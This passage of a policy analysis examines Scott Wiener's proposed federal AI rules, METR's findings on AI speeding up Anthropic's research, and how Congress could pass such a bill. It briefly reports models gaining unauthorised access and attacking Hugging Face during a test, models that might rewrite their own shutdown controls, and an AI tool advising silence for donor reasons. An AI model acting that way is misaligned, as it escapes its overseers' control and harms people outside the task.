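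Wiener has made six main demands since the election. Newsroom America reports that in an interview with MIT Technology Review he backed a strong federal regulator, testing and auditing requirements, whistleblower protection and a kill switch. In December he added a block on recursive self-improvement and a cap on compute. His campaign platform, *AI That Benefits Everyone*, covers the regulator, audits and whistleblowers in some detail but doesn't mention the kill switch, recursive self-improvement or the compute cap. Rutinel has published nothing as detailed.

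### What METR found at Anthropic

The block and the cap both target recursive self-improvement (RSI). If each generation of AI speeds up research, the next arrives sooner, and people have less time to test a model before it helps build its successor. The process could also slow down on its own, because improvements get harder to find once researchers have found the easy ones.

The report that alarmed Wiener was almost certainly METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks on it, studying Anthropic's data on its models, training compute and staff, and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team was confident that extra training compute did not explain the doubled pace of progress. The team tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration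 to AI.

The doubling is less certain than it sounds. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. METR had better evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR acknowledged that even this evidence often had several plausible interpretations.

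If the pace really has doubled, AI must be speeding up the researchers much more than twofold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the report, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). A model's capability depends on its training compute and on how efficiently the developer uses it. Suppose each had been adding one unit of progress a year. To go from two units a year to four without buying compute faster, the company needs three units from better methods, three times as many as before.

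Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a simple model in which the two matter equally:

pace of discovery ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

With the same compute, tripling the pace takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times, rising to perhaps ten because faster research uses up easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times. Both figures are rough, since the first depends on assumed weights and the second on staff judging their own productivity.

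Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in that time, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the most important assumption.

Outsiders also can't see the acceleration clearly in public models. Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at those models could argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise kept to its old rate. The acceleration shows up in unreleased models, so any law on self-improvement would need inspectors with access to them. Congress could get some of this evidence without a new law, and Mowshowitz wants it to subpoena Anthropic.

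### A block on recursive self-improvement

Wiener wants to block RSI unless and until strong guardrails exist. The hard part of writing such a law is defining what it forbids.

A loose definition would cover any material contribution by AI to a more capable AI, so an engineer who asked a coding assistant to fix a training program might be breaking the law. A strict definition would cover only a system that redesigned and retrained itself without human involvement, and a company could escape it by having an employee approve each step. Colorado's legislators faced the same problem with managers who approve whatever a program recommends.

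Congress could instead regulate the rate of progress. Anthropic's safety policy has such a threshold. According to Cotra, the company crosses it when capabilities advance twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. But a regulator relying on METR's public range of 1.1 to 2.9 could not prove in court that a company had passed the twofold threshold. A company would also cross the threshold only after the acceleration was under way.

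Wiener wants companies to spend more on safety research, but some of it would be hard to separate from dangerous work. An AI system that finds a way to make its successor more reliable may also make it more capable. A broad ban could stop both kinds of work, but an exception for safety would encourage companies to describe as much research as possible as safety work.

Other Democrats might settle for a limit on AI self-improvement. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado has suggested that AI may not need "unlimited" self-improvement, according to *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line* (Gioino, 2026).

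### A cap on computing power

A limit on compute avoids some of these arguments because it doesn't require anyone to decide whether a model is improving itself. Wiener wants to cap the compute that companies use for research, development and training, and steer the rest towards consumer products and safety research. He hasn't said how high the cap should be.

A cap needs a unit of measurement, a limit and a way to check compliance. SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations can't serve as the limit, because it only determines which models the law covers, and a company may train as many of them as it likes. A cap on each training run would also leave the number of runs unlimited, and it would miss the many smaller experiments that lead to better methods.

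Suppose a company owns 500,000 H100 chips, each achieving 40% of its top speed, as in the earlier example for SB 1047. Over a year they could perform:

500,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁷ operations

The chips' annual capacity is 63 times SB 53's threshold. An annual cap of 2 × 10²⁷ operations on research and training would leave about two-thirds of that capacity for customers and safety work. If Congress instead capped research and training at 30% of the company's compute, the limit would start at almost the same level but would double if the company bought another 500,000 chips.

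A California bill introduced on 7 December takes the second approach. Attorney General Rob Bonta and state senator Josh Becker want to limit the share of compute that the five fastest-moving AI companies can devote to RSI, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). The state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter, allowing it to respond as companies buy more chips. Companies would also file monthly safety reports, subject to independent verification. But capping compute for RSI again requires defining RSI, a problem that Wiener's broader cap on all research and training avoids.

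Checking a company's total compute is fairly easy, because large data centres are hard to hide and inspectors can compare chip purchases, electricity bills and cloud contracts. It is much harder to tell what the chips are doing. A model answering thousands of programming questions could be serving customers, undergoing a safety test or producing material to train the next model, and the calculations look much the same. An auditor would need the company's internal logs and someone able to interpret them. A company could also rent chips abroad or move work to an affiliate, so the law would have to count both.

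A cap might also slow progress less than Wiener hopes. In Cotra's simple model, halving the compute for experiments slows discovery by only about 30%. To cancel out a threefold speed-up, regulators would have to cut that compute to a ninth. Better methods also let companies reach the same capabilities with less compute. A company that halved its training compute but made training three times as efficient would still have 50% more effective compute than when it started. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap to keep capabilities level.

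### The regulator in Khanna's bill

Someone has to set these limits and inspect the companies. When Wiener called for a strong federal regulator, he pointed to legislation from Ro Khanna, probably the Human Control Over AI Act. Khanna had asked Newsom to veto SB 1047 in 2024, but this bill goes much further than SB 1047 did.

Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, describes a summary that Khanna gave to CNBC in late September. The bill would create an agency with powers to:

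- write safety rules, and set standards for testing and human control
- license the training and deployment of models
- audit frontier models and receive reports from independent auditors working inside every frontier lab
- set standards for kill switches, sandboxes and air gaps, which physically separate a computer from outside networks
- regulate the advanced chips that the labs use.

The bill would ban recursively self-improving models until federal guardrails exist and the agency approves the activity. It would also ban models that autonomously change their core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. This second ban would be easier to enforce, because an auditor can check whether a model has rewritten its shutdown controls. Enforcing the first depends on how recursive self-improvement is defined, which the summary does not specify.

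Licensing would shift the burden of proof to the company. SB 53 lets a company train and release any model as long as it follows its own published framework, while Khanna's bill would require permission from the agency, which could refuse. If the agency had too few experts to judge applications, it would either hold up harmless models or approve whatever companies sent. Wiener partly addresses this in his platform, where he says the government must compete for the best AI staff and pay them accordingly, but he is referring to advisers to federal agencies in general, in a revived US Digital Service.

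The summary names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI as the agency's focus, but not Meta, which disclosed unauthorised access by its models in 2026. A statute would probably need a general test based on compute or spending, so that new companies would not be exempt.

Employees would face criminal penalties for disabling safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment, and for knowingly deploying an unauthorised system. This could cause trouble for safety researchers, who sometimes have good reasons to switch off a safeguard, as OpenAI did for its hacking test in July. The final text would need an exception for authorised tests, and the agency would have to make sure the test environment was secure. The bill would also make it a crime against humanity to deploy an AI model that destroys civilian populations, though this seems very unlikely to deter anyone who is not already deterred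 by murder laws.

Companies would need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model. This could be a useful second check, because an insurer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to look for risks. But insurers have almost no data on AI catastrophes, so they might refuse coverage or exclude the worst cases, which are the ones the bill is about.

When Khanna described the bill in September, he was still only planning to introduce it, and by early December there was no public sign that he had. Even if he introduced it in December, he would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

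Two leading progressives, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, have a competing proposal to create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and ban "superintelligence", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Their ban would apply however a company reached that level of ability, while Khanna would ban one way of reaching it. But nobody can be sure how capable a model will be before training it, so a regulator might discover a violation of the Sanders-Casar ban too late.

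### Tests, audits and people who speak up

Wiener's platform builds on SB 53's requirements for frameworks and incident reports. Companies would also have to publish complete "model specs", usually meaning documents that set out how a model should behave. They could redact real trade secrets, but regulators could read the redacted parts. Companies would have to meet minimum safety standards, and independent third parties would check that they did.

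This would fix the main weakness of SB 53, which lets a company write its own standards. For example, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for self-improvement. When a company both sets the threshold and decides whether it has crossed it, an outsider can only disagree in public, whereas a regulator could overrule the company.

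METR's work at Anthropic also shows fairly well what an audit could do. The team saw far more than the public does, and could say publicly when Anthropic had redacted something important. But Anthropic had invited METR in, limited its access and decided what to redact. An auditor under Wiener's plan would need a legal right to enter and a regulator it could send the unredacted report to.

It is hard to decide what counts as passing a safety test. Lawmakers could require a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons, but someone still has to decide how much help is too much. If Congress writes that limit into a statute, it will soon be out of date, and if a regulator sets it, companies will lobby the regulator. Companies may also train their models to do well on the required test without making them safer in other situations.

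The platform proposes steep fines for companies that break the rules. Courts could stop development only if a company had violated the standards repeatedly and wilfully, and only until it complied. That is much milder than the block on RSI Wiener asked for in December, which would apply from the start, even to companies that had broken no rule.

Whistleblowers are the easiest source of information about unreleased models, since they already work on them. Wiener wants federal protection for "the engineers and researchers inside these companies", a wider group than the safety staff whom SB 53 covers. Congress would have to specify which dangers they can report and to whom. No federal law forbids speeding up research dangerously, so an engineer who reported it could lose her job if the law protected only reports of illegal conduct. But if the law protected disclosures to anyone, an employee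 could publish a method that helped competitors go faster. A confidential channel to the new regulator would avoid both problems, as long as the regulator read the reports. Companies could still put pressure on contractors, whom SB 53 leaves out, unless Congress covered them as well.

### A kill switch

Congress already has a kill switch bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in July. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported.

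Being able to throttle a system is useful because hospitals and utilities may come to depend on the same model that someone is misusing. A company could block one capability or one group of customers without shutting down the whole model.

The switch can't reach an open or stolen model running on someone else's computers. It also depends on somebody noticing the problem. It would have been of little use while OpenAI's models were attacking Hugging Face, because OpenAI did not yet know that its test was responsible. Better monitoring would have helped more. To show that its switch works, a company would have to practise using it while an auditor watched.

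The government could abuse the power to order a shutdown. In his platform, Wiener accuses the Trump administration of trying to "bully AI labs" into helping with autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The same administration could threaten to shut down the model of a company that refused. A law could reduce this risk by requiring evidence of a specific emergency, limiting each order to a short period and having a judge review it quickly.

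### Which demands have a precedent in state law

| Wiener's demand | Closest state precedent | What would be new |
|---|---|---|
| Federal regulator | New York's office for overseeing developers | Power to refuse a licence, as in Khanna's bill |
| Testing | SB 1047, vetoed; SB 53 requires companies to describe their tests | Minimum standards that the company does not write |
| Audits | Illinois's SB 315; SB 1047, vetoed | Auditors based inside the labs, as in Khanna's bill |
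| Whistleblower protection | SB 53, for safety staff | Protection for engineers and researchers generally |
| Kill switch | SB 1047, vetoed | Shutdown orders from the government, as in the Lieu-Moran bill |
| Block on RSI | None enacted | All of it |
| Cap on compute | None enacted | All of it |

Much of this list is a second attempt at Wiener's SB 1047, early versions of which would have created a new regulator. Of the six demands, only whistleblower protection and a weak form of the testing requirement have become law in one of Wiener's bills.

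Wiener can't point to any state's experience with the block or the cap. Bonta and Becker's bill is part of a California package that also includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). If California passed the bill, Congress could learn from the results, but Wiener wants Congress to act within 100 days.

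### Rutinel's agenda

Much less is known about what Rutinel wants from a federal AI law. His campaign slogans were about other subjects, but slogans are a poor guide to a candidate's views on technical issues. His state record on AI is a better guide, and most of it concerns people affected by companies' use of AI.

Rutinel backed both the 2024 Colorado law and its weaker replacement, so his record doesn't show whether he would want a federal law requiring companies to check for discrimination. None of Wiener's six demands would help the rejected applicant in Denver much.

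One bill in Rutinel's state record, HB 25-1212, is closer to Wiener's concerns. It dealt with whistleblowers at AI companies and failed to become law in the 2025 session. The bill suggests that he would be open to the whistleblower part of Wiener's list, but it doesn't show whether he would vote to block RSI or cap compute.

The two men have more obvious common ground on costs. In his platform, Wiener says households should pay "not one dime more" for electricity or water because of AI data centres, and proposes a fee on new data centres to help expand the grid. He also calls for larger unemployment benefits for people who lose their jobs to AI, and for taxes on companies that profit from it, including those outside the AI industry, such as drug makers. These proposals would fit easily into a campaign like Rutinel's, and voters are more likely to notice their effects than the effects of an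 audit.

### China, large companies and existing law

If the United States limits training and China doesn't, Chinese companies may catch up. This is a serious objection to the block and the cap, which would directly hold back the leading American companies. It is a weak objection to audits or whistleblower protection, which barely slow a company down. Hickenlooper wants to race China while regulating frontier models the way nuclear weapons and airplanes are regulated.

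In his bill, Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House's China committee, tries to answer the objection by asking the administration to seek enforceable agreements with China and other rivals and to use targeted export controls. An agreement would need a way to count chips and check their use, so the inspectors who enforced a domestic cap would also give American negotiators something to offer. China might still refuse, and Wiener would then have to decide whether to keep his block, which has no end date, while Chinese companies closed the gap. Supporters of a block can reply that a company that loses control of its model is no safer for having built it first, but this persuades only people who already think the danger is real.

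A different objection comes from the left. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suspect the companies' motives for wanting to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic are spending enormous sums, and a slower race would be cheaper. Dario Amodei wrote in September that the industry should slow down and suggested letting the biggest companies coordinate, which Wimbish and Dayen regard as a cartel.

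This applies more to the pact that Wiener, Bores and Didech proposed that month than to his demands on Congress. Competitors who agree to hold back their products raise an obvious antitrust problem, even if they mean well. The three legislators said that the pact would not replace government action. Under a statute, officials would set the pace, and voters could at least replace the people who appointed those officials.

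A statute could still favour large companies. Licences and insurance cost a new company proportionally more. A cap on each company's share of compute would preserve the leaders' advantage, while a fixed limit on operations would bind the biggest companies first and let smaller ones catch up. Covering only the fastest-moving companies, as Bonta and Becker propose, would spare newcomers until they became serious competitors. Khanna says he based his bill on talks with safety nonprofits, including METR, rather than on AI executives' requests. That reduces the executives' influence, but groups such as METR would be obvious candidates for the auditing work the bill creates.

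Wimbish and Dayen also ask why anyone should panic "when you could just use existing laws". One large advantage of existing law is that nobody has to wait for Congress. Bonta is already investigating OpenAI's hack, and victims of such an attack can sue for negligence. But those laws mostly apply after something has gone wrong. They give regulators no general right to inspect an unreleased model, and Anthropic could have kept METR out without breaking any of them.

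## How an AI bill could pass the new Congress

Congress could give federal inspectors the access to AI companies that existing law doesn't. Democrats will control both chambers from 3 January 2027, but President Trump can still veto their bills. Democrats can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but they will need four Republican senators to pass most bills in the Senate. To override a veto, they will need about 41 Republicans across the two chambers.

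### The seats and the arithmetic

Democrats have won 260 of the 435 House seats and Republicans have won 173. No party has had a larger House majority since the 1990 elections (Lee, 2026, *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*). The last two seats, both in Louisiana, go to runoffs between a Democrat and a Republican on 12 December (Skinner, 2026, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*). The Senate will have 54 Democrats, two independents who sit with them, and 44 Republicans.

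| Step | Votes needed | Democratic votes | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| House passes a bill | 218 | 260 | None; Democrats can lose 42 |
| House passes a bill by its fast procedure | 290 | 260 | 30 |
| Senate ends a filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Senate passes a bill | 51 | 56 | None; Democrats can lose 5 |
| House overrides a veto | 290 | 260 | 30 |
| Senate overrides a veto | 67 | 56 | 11 |

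These figures assume that everyone votes and that all Democrats vote yes. Each Democrat who votes no on ending a filibuster or overriding a veto adds one to the number of Republicans needed. If Democrats win both runoffs, they will need 28 House Republicans instead of 30 to override a veto.

Absences could also help override a veto, because an override takes two-thirds of those voting, whereas ending a filibuster takes 60 votes however many senators turn up. Republicans who disliked a veto but didn't want to vote against Trump could stay away. If 45 of them did so in the House and 16 in the Senate, Democrats could override the veto without any Republican votes.

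### Getting a bill through the House

Suppose Wiener introduces a bill in January to create a federal AI regulator, require independent audits and block RSI until the regulator approves it. The speaker then refers the bill to one or more committees, probably including Energy and Commerce, where the proposed 2025 moratorium on state AI laws began.

Most bills get no further than committee, because the chair can ignore them. Democrats will have a majority on the committee, so Wiener needs no Republican votes at this stage, but he needs the chair's support.

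That could be awkward if the bill also goes to the science committee. A party that wins the majority usually makes its senior member on a committee the chair, and Zoe Lofgren was the science committee's senior Democrat when she opposed SB 1047. Her objection that states should leave the subject to Congress wouldn't apply to a federal bill, but her doubts about the science of testing might still apply.

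After the committee stage, the Rules Committee decides how long the House will debate the bill and which amendments members can offer. The speaker's party dominates this committee, so in practice the party's leaders set these terms. The bill then needs a simple majority to pass the House.

The leadership can also use suspension of the rules, a faster procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments but requires two-thirds of the votes. Leaders mostly use it for uncontroversial bills. An AI bill that passed this way would have attracted about as many Republicans as a veto override requires.

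The Democrats' large majority helps their leadership more than it helps new members. Michele Swers, a political scientist at Georgetown University, told Lee that small groups within a party can "wield a lot of influence" when its majority is narrow. If all Republicans opposed a bill, 43 Democrats would have to join them to defeat it, so Wiener and Rutinel can't gain much by threatening to vote no, though a larger group might. *Action, not vacation* (Stan, 2026) reported that 107 House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson in September to cancel a recess and hold votes on AI safeguards.

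### Finding four Republicans in the Senate

The Senate majority leader largely controls which bills reach the floor. Democrats chose Chuck Schumer of New York for the job on 1 December, although 12 voted for Chris Van Hollen of Maryland (Lee 2026, *The Senators Who Voted for Van Hollen Over Schumer*).

Opponents can then filibuster, which means prolonging debate to prevent a vote on the bill. They can often force the 60-vote test twice, first on whether to take up the bill and then on whether to end debate. If three Democrats from Republican-leaning states opposed Wiener's bill, Schumer would need seven Republican votes.

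Winning four votes is possible. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, joined a Democrat in 2025 to sponsor a bill requiring federal testing of the most advanced AI systems. But a senator who supports testing may still oppose a new regulator or a block on RSI, so a bill that combines all three could lose votes that each part would win separately.

Democrats could change the Senate's practice so that a simple majority can end debate on any bill. That would do little for a bill that Trump opposes, because they would still need 11 Republican senators to override his veto. If he supported the bill, they could probably find the four Republicans needed to end debate under the current practice.

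They could also use budget reconciliation, which Republicans tried for the moratorium. A tax on AI companies or a fee on data centres could qualify because it raises money. Safety rules for developers probably wouldn't, for the same reason that a plain ban on state laws didn't. Trump could still veto a reconciliation bill.

### The president's choice

Trump would have ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. If he did neither while Congress was in session, it would become law without his signature, which would let him tolerate a popular bill without endorsing it.

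Trump has resisted slowing AI development and has so far relied on voluntary reviews. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) says the administration wants a "light-touch approach". Trump seems very unlikely to sign a bill that blocks RSI.

If the president vetoed Wiener's bill, the House would vote first on whether to override him, because the bill started there. The Senate would vote only if the override won two-thirds of the House vote. Republicans who supported a bill can't be relied on to override their own president. In January 2026 the House failed to override Trump's veto of a bill on a Colorado water project, although both chambers had passed the bill without a recorded vote against it.

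Congress overrode Trump once in his first term, when he vetoed the annual defence bill and more than a hundred House Republicans voted to override him. They were defending military pay and programmes that Congress had authorised every year for decades, and an AI regulator would have no such history.

### Why it was easier in Sacramento and Denver

Wiener and Rutinel passed their state bills with Democratic majorities and Democratic governors. California Democrats held more than two-thirds of both chambers in 2024, so they could have overridden Newsom's veto of SB 1047 without Republican votes, but chose not to.

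Having a governor from the same party didn't prevent a veto, but it made the next attempt easier because Newsom and Polis both had to keep working with their party's legislators. Each later signed a narrower bill.

Trump has less reason to help House Democrats find a version he can sign. But he wants a law that clearly overrides state AI rules, and only Congress can pass one. Democrats could offer limited preemption in return for federal duties on developers, much as Obernolte and Trahan tried to do. To get a signature in Washington, Wiener might have to give up some of California's power to regulate AI, rather than just parts of his own bill as he could in Sacramento.

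### What two new members can do

Wiener and Rutinel will each have one vote out of 435 and almost no seniority. They can introduce bills, as any member can, but neither can make a committee consider them.

Their committee seats will therefore matter a great deal. Neither man formally holds one yet, because the House elects committee members only after it convenes. A panel of House Democrats recommends committee assignments, and more senior members often want the same seats. Energy and Commerce would suit Wiener's plans best, but it is one of the most sought-after committees. Rutinel won a closely contested district with a large farming industry, so he may prefer a committee that deals with agriculture.

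Even a first-term member can question witnesses and propose amendments if they sit on the committee handling the bill; otherwise, they need an ally to do it for them. Ted Lieu would be an obvious ally for Wiener, since he cosponsored the kill switch bill and sits on a panel preparing House Democrats' AI policies. Ro Khanna would be another, although he opposed SB 1047.

Small amendments may be a better use of their time than large bills. For example, Wiener could try to amend another member's bill so that its whistleblower protection covers all engineers, not only safety staff. Rutinel could propose that any preemption clause expressly exempt state laws on automated decisions, which would protect Colorado's notices and appeals however a court later interpreted the rest of the clause.

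They could also try to add AI provisions to bills that Congress can't easily abandon, such as the annual defence bill and the bills that fund the government. A president has to accept or veto each of these as a whole. A funding bill could give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a larger budget, and the defence bill could require safety tests of models that the military buys. But the leadership and the committees control these bills too, and many other members want to add provisions of their own. House Republicans controlled the chamber in 2025 and still failed to get the moratorium into that year's defence bill.

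Hearings need no Republican support and no presidential signature. From 3 January, Democratic chairs will be able to issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) is a running list of the technology investigations that lawmakers have promised, including some into AI companies, chips and data centres. A committee could demand the evidence on RSI that Anthropic redacted from METR's public report without waiting for a new law, though if the company refused, the dispute could last for months.

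### A select committee on AI

After the election, Wiener said he would like to join a House select committee on AI if Democrats set one up. That committee was still only a possibility, and the more concrete proposals that autumn were for a Senate committee or one with members from both chambers.

- Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan Senate committee in September, as Keith (2026), in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*, reported.
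- John Hickenlooper of Colorado suggested a Senate committee with real "power and resources" in a letter published by Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) on 19 November.
- Van Hollen promised a bipartisan joint committee as part of his campaign for majority leader, according to Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*.
- Elissa Slotkin of Michigan wants a joint committee modelled on the one that Congress created for atomic energy in 1946, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus*.

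The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, also prefers a joint committee. It argues in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* that the danger from automated AI research is urgent enough for Congress to act decisively.

A House committee would be the easiest to create, because the House could do it with Democratic votes alone. A joint committee also needs the Senate's agreement, and Republicans there could filibuster, though neither kind of committee needs Trump's signature.

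How much a new AI committee could do would depend on its powers. Select committees can usually investigate and recommend but can't send bills to the floor. The House's select committee on China has had to rely on other committees to advance its proposals. The atomic energy committee, by contrast, could write bills and had authority over almost all nuclear legislation. Existing chairs would probably resist giving an AI committee that much power, because their own committees would lose it.

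The atomic energy committee is also a slightly worrying model. It did much of its work in secret, and critics accused it of promoting the industry it was supposed to oversee. Congress abolished it in 1977. Members of an AI committee would also be tempted to promote the AI industry, since they would depend on the companies for information and might come to share their outlook.

George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, both Democrats, are starting a House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who cosponsored the kill switch bill. A caucus is an informal group that can't subpoena anyone or amend a bill, but it would still be useful to Wiener, who needs to meet Republicans interested in AI safety and rarely needed Republican votes in the California legislature.

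### Where the leaders and factions stand

Hakeem Jeffries of New York, whom House Democrats nominated for speaker by 251 votes to 11, said on 13 September that lawmakers must "act urgently" on AI, according to ABC News' *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI* (2026). That doesn't commit him to a particular bill, and he has been more specific about investigating the chipmaker Nvidia and the Commerce Department.

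One of Jeffries's staff built an AI program that tracked lawmakers' posts and drafted lines for him. Mesa, in *Democrats’ AI Dilemma*, relays a report that in September the program recommended "hearings/oversight" on AI "rather than a bill". It also suggested not echoing a former Anthropic researcher's warnings, because of the company's donations to Democrats. Jeffries's office said he didn't know about the program and never used its material, so this is poor evidence of what he thinks. Donations are a bad reason to keep quiet about a safety warning. The advice about hearings was reasonable in September, when Republicans controlled both chambers, but it is less so now that Democrats can bring bills to a vote.

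As majority leader in 2023, Schumer led an effort to win bipartisan support for AI legislation, but he held much of the discussion in private. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) calls that a serious mistake. Senators may speak more frankly in private, but voters can't see what companies asked for or who agreed to it. The 2023 meetings produced no general law on AI safety.

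Other Senate Democrats have gone further than their leader. Van Hollen proposed mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and liability for developers. In his letter, Hickenlooper asked the next leader to "consider banning" RSI, which is close to Wiener's position. Hickenlooper also represents Rutinel's state, Colorado, and could be a senior ally on this subject if Rutinel wants one.

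Bernie Sanders of Vermont, one of the two independents, wants to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. By June, Democrats had split between those seeking a compromise with Republicans and those wanting sweeping rules, as Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported. By 20 November, Democrats in the Senate were also debating how to set guardrails quickly, according to Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026).

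Among Republicans, Johnson has put the responsibility for safety on the companies. Moran is more open to legislation, as is Obernolte, whose June draft had two other Republican supporters. At most four House Republicans have put their names to these proposals, and an override would need 30. Others may vote for a bill they wouldn't sponsor.

Thomas Massie, an outgoing Kentucky Republican, doubts that Congress will regulate the industry properly. He wrote that it would never "bite the hand that feeds it", because technology executives fund politicians and help write the rules. The money is a concern, but in 2026 some of it came from donors who wanted stricter rules.

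### A narrow bill or a broad one

Londono sees the veto threat as an opportunity. Democrats want heavy regulation and the White House wants little, so Londono argues that only a light bill that addresses the main concerns can become law. The arithmetic mostly supports this, since a bill needs either Trump's consent or 41 Republicans willing to defy him, and each ambitious provision makes both harder to get.

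The argument for a broader bill is that voters are worried about AI. Newsweek cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI and 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies. According to Hickok and Rotenberg, more than half of midterm voters told exit pollsters that AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their choice for Congress. Hickenlooper calls the next two years an "audition" for the presidential election, with AI safety as one of three priorities.

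These figures show that doing nothing is unpopular, but not that voters want a cap on computing power. Almost anyone can agree to "guardrails", which could mean anything from a published safety plan to a ban. The exit poll combined AI with data centres, so some of those voters may have been thinking about their electricity bills. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) found that AI was rarely the headline issue in the campaign.

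The election may also have made an override harder, because many of the Republicans who lost held competitive seats and had the most reason to worry about moderate voters. The remaining Republicans are on average from safer districts, where a primary challenger backed by Trump may be a bigger threat than a Democrat. The threat from Democrats could be greater in the Senate. Eighteen of the 44 Republicans there hold seats that are up for election in 2028, and Democrats have just won in Kansas, Mississippi and Texas.

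Public concern could still push a narrow bill towards stricter rules. Trump might accept audits and incident reports that he would have rejected a year earlier, especially if the bill also overrode some state laws. Some executives now want regulation too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would help advocate for strong guardrails, but would support a complete pause only if it were verifiable and included China. His support for guardrails makes it harder for opponents to say that the whole industry considers such rules unworkable.

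Nuala O'Connor, an AI governance expert, told Newsweek that it was uncertain whether the government has a legal way to make the industry slow down. Congress could probably create one by statute, since it has broad power over interstate commerce. O'Connor expects it to choose narrower measures, such as product liability and export controls.

House Democrats could pass Wiener's broad bill to show what the party wants while senators negotiate a smaller one on audits and reporting. The risk is that Democrats reject the smaller bill as too weak and end up with no law before the 2028 election. But if a serious accident made the broad bill politically possible, Congress would act faster with a text that members had already debated and amended.

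Wiener wants the new Congress to act within its first 100 days, which end on 12 April 2027. The House could vote on a bill by then if Jeffries made it a priority. Getting a bill through the Senate and signed by then would require an early agreement with Trump.
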